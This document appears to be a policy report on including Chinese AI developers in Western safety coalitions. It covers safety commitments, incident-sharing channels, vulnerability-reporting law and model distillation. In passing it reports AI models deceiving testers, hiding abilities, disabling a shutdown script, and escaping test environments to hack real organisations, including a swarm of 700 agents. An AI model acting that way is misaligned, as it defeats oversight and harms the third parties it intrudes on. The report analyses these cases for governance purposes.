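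Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 companies, but the organisers had approached others, according to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). The domestic *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) came from the China AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The first signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, but not Moonshot.

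| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for severe risks, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines that each company defines |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if risks stay above the thresholds | No such promise |
| Publication | A safety framework by the Paris summit | Safety measures, capabilities and limitations, with no deadline |
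| Testing | Internal and external tests for severe and novel threats | Tests before release, with priority to reasoning and to uses such as healthcare and finance |
| Open-weight models | No specific promise | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Data | No specific promise on training data | Protection against data poisoning, encryption and access controls |

Singer found the wording similar enough to suggest that the Chinese drafters had worked from the Seoul text. They mainly left out the promise to abandon a model that remains too risky. Suppose a signatory to each text finds that its new model makes novices much better at a step in building a weapon. If that exceeds the Seoul signatory's threshold, the company has to reduce the risk or abandon the model. The Chinese signatory has to manage the risk and disclose it to the public, but can release the model without breaking its commitments.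 Singer suggests that Beijing wanted to show it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines might have looked too restrictive.

The Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer six months behind could argue that none of its models qualify. Signatories also promise to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details they can't publish, which means Zhipu would share those details with the Chinese government.

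In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and its partners issued a revised version of the Chinese commitments, which Secrss (2025) reproduces in Chinese and English. The new version added promises to cooperate internationally and to guard against the misuse of advanced AI in high-risk settings. But it removed a line about assessing "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and it still included no thresholds and no promise to stop.

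Even so, the domestic promises could turn out to be more binding. According to Singer, recommendations the alliance's working groups made in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### Who has kept the promises

None of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by late 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which called compliance elsewhere "patchy". Missing the deadline had no formal consequence. The UK government last updated its list of signatories on 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit, and that update only added names.

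Western signatories have done better at publishing safety frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers' safety practices, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks. Some of these still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. The institute links the improvement to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, so the companies may have been responding more to the law than to their Seoul commitments.

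American companies are also weakening their commitments to pause. Anthropic scored highest in every category of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but the following summer the institute urged it to restore the commitment to pause that it had weakened. A coalition that demanded a firm commitment from Alibaba would have to ask the same of its existing members.

The nearest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a procedure for managing severe risks, along with the results of tests they ran on Chinese and foreign models using Britain's Inspect software. However, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not obliged to follow the procedure. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has also published accounts by some signatories, including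 DeepSeek, of how they carried out the domestic commitments, but these are weak evidence because the companies are describing their own work.

In October 2026, AI Safety in China reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot was curbing the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on a visit to China's main AI conference in July, concluded that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. Several people told Asia Society's researchers that American chip controls leave Chinese developers with less computing power for safety tests. This may limit large evaluations, but it doesn't prevent companies from writing down their thresholds.

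The newest tracking, Concordia AI's risk monitor, assesses models rather than promises. Concordia introduced it in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, and it covers 15 Chinese and Western developers and four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control). In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. These trends are for the whole group, so they can't show whether signing a commitment made any developer safer.

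This record suggests that Chinese developers would probably follow a standard their own regulator wanted. There is little reason to expect them to follow one that only foreign companies asked for. Western developers also seem to do more when a law is coming.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Foreign safety institutes that want to discuss standards with a Chinese counterpart usually turn to the China AI Safety and Development Association. It launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025 and presents itself as China's version of an AI safety institute. The most detailed study of it is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), by Singer, Elmgren and Guest, who also wrote the AI Frontiers article.

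The association is a coalition of existing institutions, and its Chinese name literally translates as "network". Its members include Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Tsinghua University, where the association has its address. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist; and Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council.

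None of them can order a developer to do anything on the association's behalf. The association mainly represents China abroad, and it also advises the government. Some of its members test models, but the association does not. AI Frontiers reported that it had no dedicated staff or budget in late 2025. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, a powerful planning agency, has confirmed that the government backs the association, but their exact relationship is unclear.

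An agreement with the association could therefore influence Chinese policy through its well-connected leaders, but it would not bind DeepSeek. Foreign negotiators who wanted a binding rule would need to deal with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, or one of the ministries. They would have a similar problem in Washington because, according to Asia Society, no single institution there is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions.

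### How far Chinese and Western standards match

The Cyberspace Administration has been slow to issue new binding laws on AI. It keeps its influence through a technical committee, TC260, which updates a national safety framework every year, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. This framework covers the whole industry, unlike the company documents of the same name. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 published the latest version on 14 September 2026. Research institutes and companies helped draft it.

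Western safety researchers would recognise much of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Its list of risks includes models that deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or acquire computer permissions without authorisation. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others that broke out of a test environment and hacked real systems. It also warns that users can remove safeguards from open-weight models, and that developers cannot then repair every copy.

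Other parts of TC260's list would be much harder for a Western coalition to adopt. One of the harms it lists is the output of illegal information, which in China can include political speech. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that some of what the Chinese state means by AI safety is "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". TC260 also counts foreign export controls as a danger to the AI supply chain, so a government that endorsed the whole list would be criticising American policy.

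The framework is not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, in an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). How Chinese regulators use it matters more than how many risks it lists, and so far they have concentrated on information security and political content, as Asia Society found in July. The same month, Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that the authorities had begun work on a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. Severe risks can also drop out as standards become more official. An early draft of a TC260 document on generative AI mentioned deception by AI systems and biological weapons production, but the first draft of the national standard developed from it did not.

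Even so, severe risks are getting more attention. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology added them to its safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. In July President Xi made his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI, though DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* doubts that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

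Chinese institutions read Western research, used British testing software and borrowed language from Seoul while Chinese developers were outside the Frontier Model Forum. Membership would probably add little to the list of risks the two sides already agree on, but it could add more on thresholds and on the promise to stop, which the Chinese drafters left out when they borrowed the rest.

### What two sets of standards would cost

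A developer that sells in both markets would have to do much of its testing twice. Suppose, for illustration, that Western and Chinese authorities each require 100 tests, and 60 of them measure the same thing. If neither side accepts the other's results, the developer runs 200 tests. If both accept each other's results on the common tests, it runs 140. The saving would matter most to small developers, since a test costs about the same however many customers a company has. Each side could accept the 60 common tests without accepting the other's remaining 40, so a Western coalition could recognise a Chinese test for hacking ability and ignore one for political content.

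Third countries would have a harder time. If a country's banks used an American model and its hospitals used a Chinese one, its officials would have to compare two kinds of certificate, probably without a national laboratory to check either. Chinese standards will affect such countries even if they don't adopt them, because the standards influence how Chinese developers build models that people use worldwide. The Carnegie Endowment made this point about the previous version of TC260's framework.

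A country that gave in to US pressure to stay out of Chinese AI initiatives would also lose contact with the people who write the Chinese tests, although its companies could still download Chinese models.

Nobody seems to have estimated these costs, and they will stay fairly small as long as most of the standards are voluntary. Western and Chinese bodies can also reduce them without joining the same organization. In 2025, for example, the British Standards Institution, a UN agency, Ant Group and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology jointly issued principles for the safety of open-source models, according to City News Service's *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025).

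### Zhipu AI and the exception for standards work

Zhipu is the best test of how much a signature matters, because the American Commerce Department sanctioned it in January 2025 by adding it to the Entity List, eight months after it signed in Seoul and less than a month before its safety framework was due. The department said Zhipu's AI research helped to modernise the Chinese military, which Zhipu disputed.

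The listing was probably not the main reason Zhipu missed the deadline, because the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments later did not fulfil them either. It could still have contributed, since Zhipu had less reason to please Western governments once one of them had sanctioned it.

Zhipu eventually did something close to what it had promised when it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026. A Seoul signatory is supposed to say in advance what result would lead it to delay a model. Zhipu had published no such threshold, so outsiders could not tell whether two weeks was enough or whether the company would do the same next time.

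The licence requirement that came with the listing normally applies even to technology that isn't sensitive. In 2020 the US Commerce Department added an exception for standards work to its export rules so that American companies could keep taking part in standards bodies alongside Huawei. It extended the exception to other listed companies in 2022 and revised the wording in July 2024.

Under the 2024 wording, the exception covers software and technology that face only the lightest export controls, as well as some encryption technology. Americans may release these to a listed company to develop, adopt or apply a standard, as long as the participants intend to publish it. The export rules don't apply to information that is already public.

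American engineers could therefore probably help Zhipu write a public definition of an AI incident or a public procedure for measuring how much a model helps a novice. The exception would not let them share private test questions or a working method for bypassing a safeguard, because nobody intends to publish those as a standard. This fits the case for sharing protocols first. It is less clear whether discussing one company's safety framework would count as standards work.

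This uncertainty affects more than Zhipu. In March 2025 the department also listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of China's safety association. AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage even non-commercial contact. The US government has also listed Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime, which all signed the Chinese commitments.

Asia Society reports that Chinese participants at the July conference asked for removal from the Entity List more often than any other goodwill gesture. Removal would be a poor reward for publishing a safety framework, because the US Commerce Department listed Zhipu over its military connections, and a company can test its models carefully while still working for the army. A licence for a particular safety project would let the work go ahead without dismissing the concern about military ties.

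### What membership would lend a company

Some critics would object to admitting Chinese developers even if the developers learned nothing from it, because membership would make them look trustworthy. When a company belongs to a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders can reasonably infer that its competitors have accepted its safety practices. A ministry choosing a model for its schools might rely on that inference instead of running its own tests.

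The Chinese state could benefit too. If a government proposed to ban a Chinese model, Beijing could reply that America's own AI companies treat its developer as a responsible partner. It could also present its rules, including censorship, as one accepted version of AI safety. China Media Project warns that the Communist Party's aims for AI constrain individual companies and scientists, so a firm may be unable to keep a promise it made sincerely. The objection is strongest for companies the state owns, such as China Mobile and China Telecom, whose AI business also signed the Chinese commitments. *Red Lines* (2026) calls China's advanced AI systems "a serious and growing threat" to American security, and people who share that view would not want to help any of these firms find customers.

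The Seoul summit gives this objection some support. The UK government announced that companies "including from China and the UAE" had promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not reduce. Zhipu got this publicity before it had done anything to keep the promise, and it stayed on the list of signatories after missing the deadline.

It is much less clear that the publicity influenced anyone's decisions. The American government sanctioned Zhipu despite its signature, and NVIDIA hosted Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model despite the sanctions. But both know a great deal about AI, and an official without technical staff might give more weight to a membership list.

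Supporters of inclusion can answer that membership should depend on conduct. A coalition could publish what each member has done, forbid members to mention their membership in advertising, and let membership lapse automatically when a company's safety framework is late. Under such a rule, Zhipu would have lost its place in February 2025, and so would any Western signatory that missed the deadline. Defenders of exclusion may doubt that a coalition would suspend a Chinese company if Beijing was likely to take it as an insult. An automatic rule helps because nobody has to vote for the suspension, but members would have to refuse to make exceptions for companies they favor.

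Critics can also hold a company to a public promise. AI Frontiers could report that Zhipu had broken its promise, but it could not have said the same of Moonshot, which signed neither original list. Chinese companies can gain respectability without joining a Western coalition, for example through joint projects like the one with the British Standards Institution.

Nobody appears to have measured how much Forum membership would influence buyers. Researchers could show procurement officials in several countries the same description of a Chinese model, tell a random half that its developer is a Forum member, and compare how many in each half would shortlist the model. With about 400 officials in each half, they would have a good chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, but not a rise to 42%. The effect on governments would be harder to study, because governments rarely ban or sanction AI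 developers and each such decision has many causes.

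## Information about incidents and vulnerabilities

News of an accident is most useful while the same thing could still happen to someone else, whereas developers can compare written standards at any time. An incident report describes something that went wrong, and a vulnerability report describes a weakness that somebody could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn one another about both, but Chinese developers are outside that exchange.

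### What developers learn from one another's accidents

An incident report can show other developers a failure they had not thought to look for. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked as a swarm of 700 agents. A developer that had only tested whether a single agent could escape would know to test large groups too. That lesson stays useful for years, and developers can apply it without the details of the attack.

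A report can also warn other developers before the same failure happens to them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes an earlier accident in June, when an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise got into non-public parts of an Australian service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen any patient's records. If OpenAI noticed the accident at the time, a prompt warning would have given Anthropic a few weeks to check its own test environments before its models compromised three other organisations in July.

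Many reports together give a base rate, the number of incidents divided by the number of opportunities for one. Suppose one developer reports four escapes in 2,000 long test runs and another reports one in 100 runs. The second developer's rate is five times as high, at 1% compared with 0.2%. But rates based on so few incidents are very uncertain. If incidents are independent, the typical error in a count of k is about √k, so a count of four could easily be off by half. If reports from Chinese members raised the count to 16, the typical error would fall to a quarter of the count, provided their models and tests were similar enough to combine with the others.

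Outsiders can already learn a fair amount from public reporting about how Chinese models fail. Testers found that Kimi K3 had acted outside the limits of a safety test and that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can look for similar failures.

Early warnings are much scarcer. Both of OpenAI's accidents happened during training or internal testing, when no outsider had the model. A similar accident at DeepSeek would become public only if DeepSeek, the victim or the Chinese government disclosed it. Such accidents will probably become more likely in China. In May, the Carnegie Endowment expected that Chinese models would soon pose cyber risks comparable to those of the leading American ones.

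Base rates for Chinese models don't seem to exist. Concordia AI's risk monitor scores models on tests but does not count accidents, and Chinese developers do not publish how many test runs they carry out. American developers publish little of this either.

By excluding Chinese developers, the coalition therefore loses mostly early warnings and base rates, and only to the extent that Chinese members would have reported honestly. They would have reasons not to. For example, a Chinese company that admitted its model had hacked an American firm could expect someone in Congress to use the admission as an argument for sanctions.

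### The US-China incident channel

The US government seems to have considered an arrangement between companies before it proposed one between governments. Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), a Reuters report from 7 September, cites an anonymous source who said the United States had floated a plan to ask American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Nikkei report from the same month that American negotiators would ask laboratories on both sides to share threat information.

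At a meeting in Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc notes that the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks, and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the idea.

It accepted within the week. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published the day after President Xi's state visit ended, includes an agreement to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The list gives no further details about the channel and does not mention companies sharing threat information.

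The two governments also used different terms for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Bessent later spoke of serious incidents involving a country's "SI" models, while the Chinese text refers to AI incidents. The difference is probably only in vocabulary, because the Trump administration uses "SI" for advanced AI in general. But officials who have to decide quickly whether to make a call will need to know which systems the agreement covers.

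Very little about the channel has become clearer since. Bessent's speech on 10 November mostly repeated the September announcement. A week later, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what kind of incident would trigger an alert, or how either government should respond to one. On 19 November the leaders agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent's remarks the next day, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), concerned human control of military decisions and added nothing about the channel. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working.

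These details will largely determine whether the channel is useful. Suppose an American company's model escapes from a test and gets into the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese defenders would see an intrusion coming from American servers and might take it for an attack by the American state. An American official could call to explain that it was an accident, list the computers involved and confirm that the developer had shut the model down. That would work only if the American official knew whom to call and the Chinese official understood what the call meant. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

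Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has called for named contacts and a list of reportable incidents, and he told Lim and Kok that the countries also need emergency procedures. He thinks the channel could become their first mechanism specifically for an AI crisis, and points out that it would not require them to trust each other first.

Earlier direct lines between the United States and China have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Better procedures would reduce confusion about whom to call, but they would not help if Beijing chose not to answer.

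### What a line between governments leaves out

Developers usually notice an AI accident before any government does. Under the September agreement, news of an accident at Moonshot would have to go to a Chinese ministry, then to Washington, and then to Anthropic or Google. If each of the three steps took two days, the American developers would hear about it after six days. They would also have no way to ask Moonshot's engineers follow-up questions.

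A national security threshold would exclude most of what developers could learn from. If a model tries to leave its test environment and fails, nobody is harmed and no official would call Beijing about it, but its developer has learned something that others could use. The Australian accident might not have qualified either, since it affected a third country and apparently exposed no one's records.

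Governments may also have reasons to withhold the information they receive. If a Chinese company's report revealed a flaw in widely used software, an American intelligence agency might prefer to exploit the flaw rather than tell American companies about it, and Chinese agencies would have the same incentive.

Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the question was whether the two countries would use the mechanism effectively. Lim and Kok also note that the mechanism does not include the private sector. The reported plan for laboratories to share threat information would have filled this gap. It would also have required American companies to cooperate with several of the Chinese firms that Washington was publicly accusing of copying American models.

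The channel shows that the two countries can arrange emergency warnings without any Chinese company joining a Western safety body. Membership would mainly add reports of near misses and explanations from engineers.

### China's 48-hour rule

The main argument against sharing this information with Chinese developers is that a vulnerability report shows exactly where a flaw is, so anyone who has it can attack every system whose owner has not yet fixed the flaw. In the four-risk framework described earlier, this is the risk of giving a rival a chance to do harm.

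Chinese law gives a concrete reason to worry about sharing vulnerabilities with Chinese developers. The Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, require providers of network hardware and software to report a vulnerability in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The report must describe the flaw's technical characteristics and list the affected products and versions, and the deadline applies whether or not the provider has a fix. If an American company told a Chinese firm about a flaw in the firm's software, and the firm needed 30 days to repair it, the ministry could know about the unrepaired flaw for 28 of those days.

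In 2022 Microsoft said that a recent increase in attacks by China-based hackers using previously unknown flaws probably reflected the first full year of the rule. That is plausible, but attacks could have risen for other reasons, and outsiders can rarely trace an attack to a particular report.

The duty to report falls only on the provider of the flawed product. If a coalition told Alibaba about a weakness in Google's browser, the 48-hour deadline would not apply to Alibaba, although the regulations encourage anyone who finds a vulnerability to report it. The regulations do not specifically address AI incidents. A flaw in the software that runs a model would probably count as a vulnerability in a network product. It is much less clear whether a prompt that gets around a chatbot's safeguards would count, since the regulations predate ChatGPT.

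Chinese officials, however, have expected more than the text requires. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program built into a huge number of computer systems, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the program. The ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well, even though Alibaba did not make Log4j. A Chinese company would therefore be rash to withhold any serious vulnerability from the ministry to keep a promise to foreign competitors.

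The same regulations restrict what a Chinese member could share. They forbid anyone to pass an undisclosed vulnerability to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's provider. Alibaba could tell OpenAI about a flaw in OpenAI's software, but it could not tell the whole Forum about an unfixed flaw in a third company's product. As full members, Chinese developers would therefore receive much more information about vulnerabilities from American members than they could provide.

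This gives no reason to withhold a report that contains no exploitable flaw. If Google told Alibaba that a model had escaped because testers had left a password on the test machine, the ministry would learn only that testers shouldn't leave passwords on test machines.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Two American developers recently had to decide how much to share about an unusually dangerous discovery. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found flaws, while testing unreleased models, in the mathematics behind some of the cryptographic methods that keep the internet secure. An ordinary software patch cannot fix such flaws, so users have to switch to different methods. The companies recommended the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on mathematics without these flaws and were designed to withstand quantum computers.

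The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have kept their methods and the exact dates of discovery private and have restricted access to the findings. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) briefed at least one ally, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The companies' statement mentions no government except the American one, and nobody appears to have said publicly whether Washington told Beijing.

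Secrecy caused problems even among Americans. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards, or explained whether the discoveries broke them or only weakened the assumptions behind them. Without these details, people online spread rumours that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

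Other announcements added to the confusion. Earlier that week Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on two of the post-quantum methods, and two days later the NSA urged that their adoption be sped up immediately. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. A US official eventually told people they did not have to hoard food.

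Chinese banks, hospitals and developers presumably depend on much of the same cryptography, and the companies could have told them more. But they already have the most useful information, because the recommended standards are public and anyone can adopt them.

Naming the affected methods would have helped a Chinese bank decide which systems to replace first and calmed some of the speculation. But it would also have shown every capable attacker where to look, and some will soon have strong mathematical models of their own. Even the public advice offers some clue to which methods are affected, since the post-quantum standards mainly replace a few well-known methods, such as RSA, for exchanging keys and signing messages.

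Describing the attack itself would have been far more dangerous and hardly more useful to defenders, who have to make the same switch however the attack works. If the weaknesses turn out to let someone decrypt messages, a government could read intercepted traffic it had already stored, even if users later switched methods. But without seeing the work, independent cryptographers can't check it or confirm for themselves that the replacement standards are free of the same problem.

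The weaknesses may not stay secret for long. The companies wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". If Chinese models reach the necessary ability nine months after American ones, the upper end of recent estimates, someone in China could find the same weaknesses in the second half of 2027. The real delay could be longer, because the estimates compare released models. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have switched their own systems by mid-2027, but slower organisations may not have.

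The one valuable thing membership could have given Chinese developers was advance notice to test whether a coming open-weight model could find such weaknesses. Z.ai can add safeguards to its own service, but not to weights that people have already downloaded. But every developer has known since 5 December that models can find these weaknesses. A private warning would have come somewhat earlier, and it would have given a potential rival a head start in searching for them. In this case exclusion probably protected something important, and little was lost.

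The American complaint about China's reporting rule is that a ministry may learn about a flaw before the public can defend against it. Chinese officials could fairly make a similar complaint about the United States. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, has known about these weaknesses for some time, and the rest of the world still does not know what they are. As far as is publicly known, the American companies reported them voluntarily rather than under a deadline, but that does not make a Chinese company using the affected methods any safer.

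### Attackers who use cheap open models

Attackers do not need secret algorithms to do harm. In November, Bessent said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. Someone with little money could run an open-weight model or buy access to a closed one from an unauthorized reseller.

Secrecy matters less when attackers use familiar methods, because defenders can tell one another, and Chinese companies, what is happening without revealing anything attackers do not already know. For example, a warning that attackers have started retrying a failed login method for days instead of hours would help a hospital set its alarms but would not help anyone break in.

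Chinese developers could share little information about attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they do. Z.ai, for example, could report abusive customers of its own service, but it would know no more than anyone else about a criminal who had downloaded GLM-5.3. Companies that rent out computing power and host models may have better information about such attackers than the developers do.

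Resellers are a more promising subject for an exchange. A reseller that loses its accounts with one company can open new ones with another, and American and Chinese developers both lose money when this happens. They could share the payment patterns or email domains that resellers use. American companies would have to leave out the signs they use to detect copying of their models, because some of the suspected copiers would receive the information.

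### What a shared report should contain

Developers can usually tell Chinese counterparts that an incident happened, how serious it was and how to defend against it. They should withhold whatever would let a reader reproduce it. After an accident like July's, a report to all developers might explain that a large group of agents had left a training environment and attacked another company, give the length of time they went unnoticed, and include a recommendation that other developers restrict their test machines' internet access. It would leave out the flaws the agents exploited and the commands they used. The companies responsible for the flawed software would get those details privately so they could fix it.

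Revealing only that something is possible can sometimes be dangerous. Other researchers may learn from the news that a model has broken a cryptographic method that the search is worth the expense. A repair can also reveal a flaw, because attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. So for a few discoveries, a developer may reasonably delay the announcement until most affected users can protect themselves.

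Delaying the technical details would solve much of the remaining problem, because a full description of a flaw is dangerous while people are still exposed to it and mostly educational afterwards. A coalition could warn Chinese developers immediately and send them the technical account a fixed period after the repair, say 90 days, when the Chinese ministry would gain little from reading it. This would not cover weaknesses that take years to remove, such as those in cryptography.

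## Espionage and capability leakage

Even if American companies withhold technical details, Chinese developers may get them by stealing the weights of an American model, hiring someone who knows how an American company trains its models, training on the answers a model gives its customers, or reading published papers. Joining a safety body would give them one more way to learn such details. The added leakage from admitting them is therefore only what they would learn there and would not have learned otherwise.

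### Stolen weights and disloyal employees

A rival would gain most from stealing weights, because it could then run the model, study it or strip its safeguards. Nobody appears to have publicly documented a case in which a Chinese developer took the weights of a leading American model. Such a theft could easily stay secret, since the thief would hide it and the victim might not notice. Joining the Frontier Model Forum would not give a Chinese company any weights, because the American members have no reason to share theirs even with one another. But membership could help a thief if members discussed in detail how they guard their weights.

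Employees are a proven route for leaking AI secrets. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. Prosecutors said his documents indicated plans to copy Google's large-scale computing platform and upgrade it for China's needs, as Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports.

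A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as being for China's benefit. Judge Vince Chhabria later set aside the espionage counts because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, but the trade-secret convictions stand. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

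The Ding case is good evidence that one employee can steal a great deal, but weak evidence of a campaign directed by Beijing. Ding also did not need Google to have any contact with a Chinese developer. A joint working group would introduce Chinese companies to more American engineers they might recruit, but those companies can already meet engineers at conferences or approach them online.

### Distillation through ordinary accounts

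Distillation requires only access to a model's answers. Answers that include the model's reasoning are the most valuable, because a weaker model trained on them can learn how to work through a problem as well as what to conclude.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but in February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic watched MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, but in part of it Claude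 graded answers against a set of criteria, and a developer can use those grades to train a model.

Anthropic next accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. It made the accusation in a June letter to American lawmakers, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave much higher figures and named more companies. The last column below divides each total by the number of days.

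| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a resale service through a shell company. The totals include only the exchanges Anthropic detected, so the real ones may be higher. But not every exchange provides new training data, since Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

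OpenAI and Microsoft made a similar accusation in January 2025, alleging that DeepSeek had stolen components of ChatGPT. OpenAI repeated the allegation in a February 2026 letter to the House Select Committee on China, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). On 30 September, it also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

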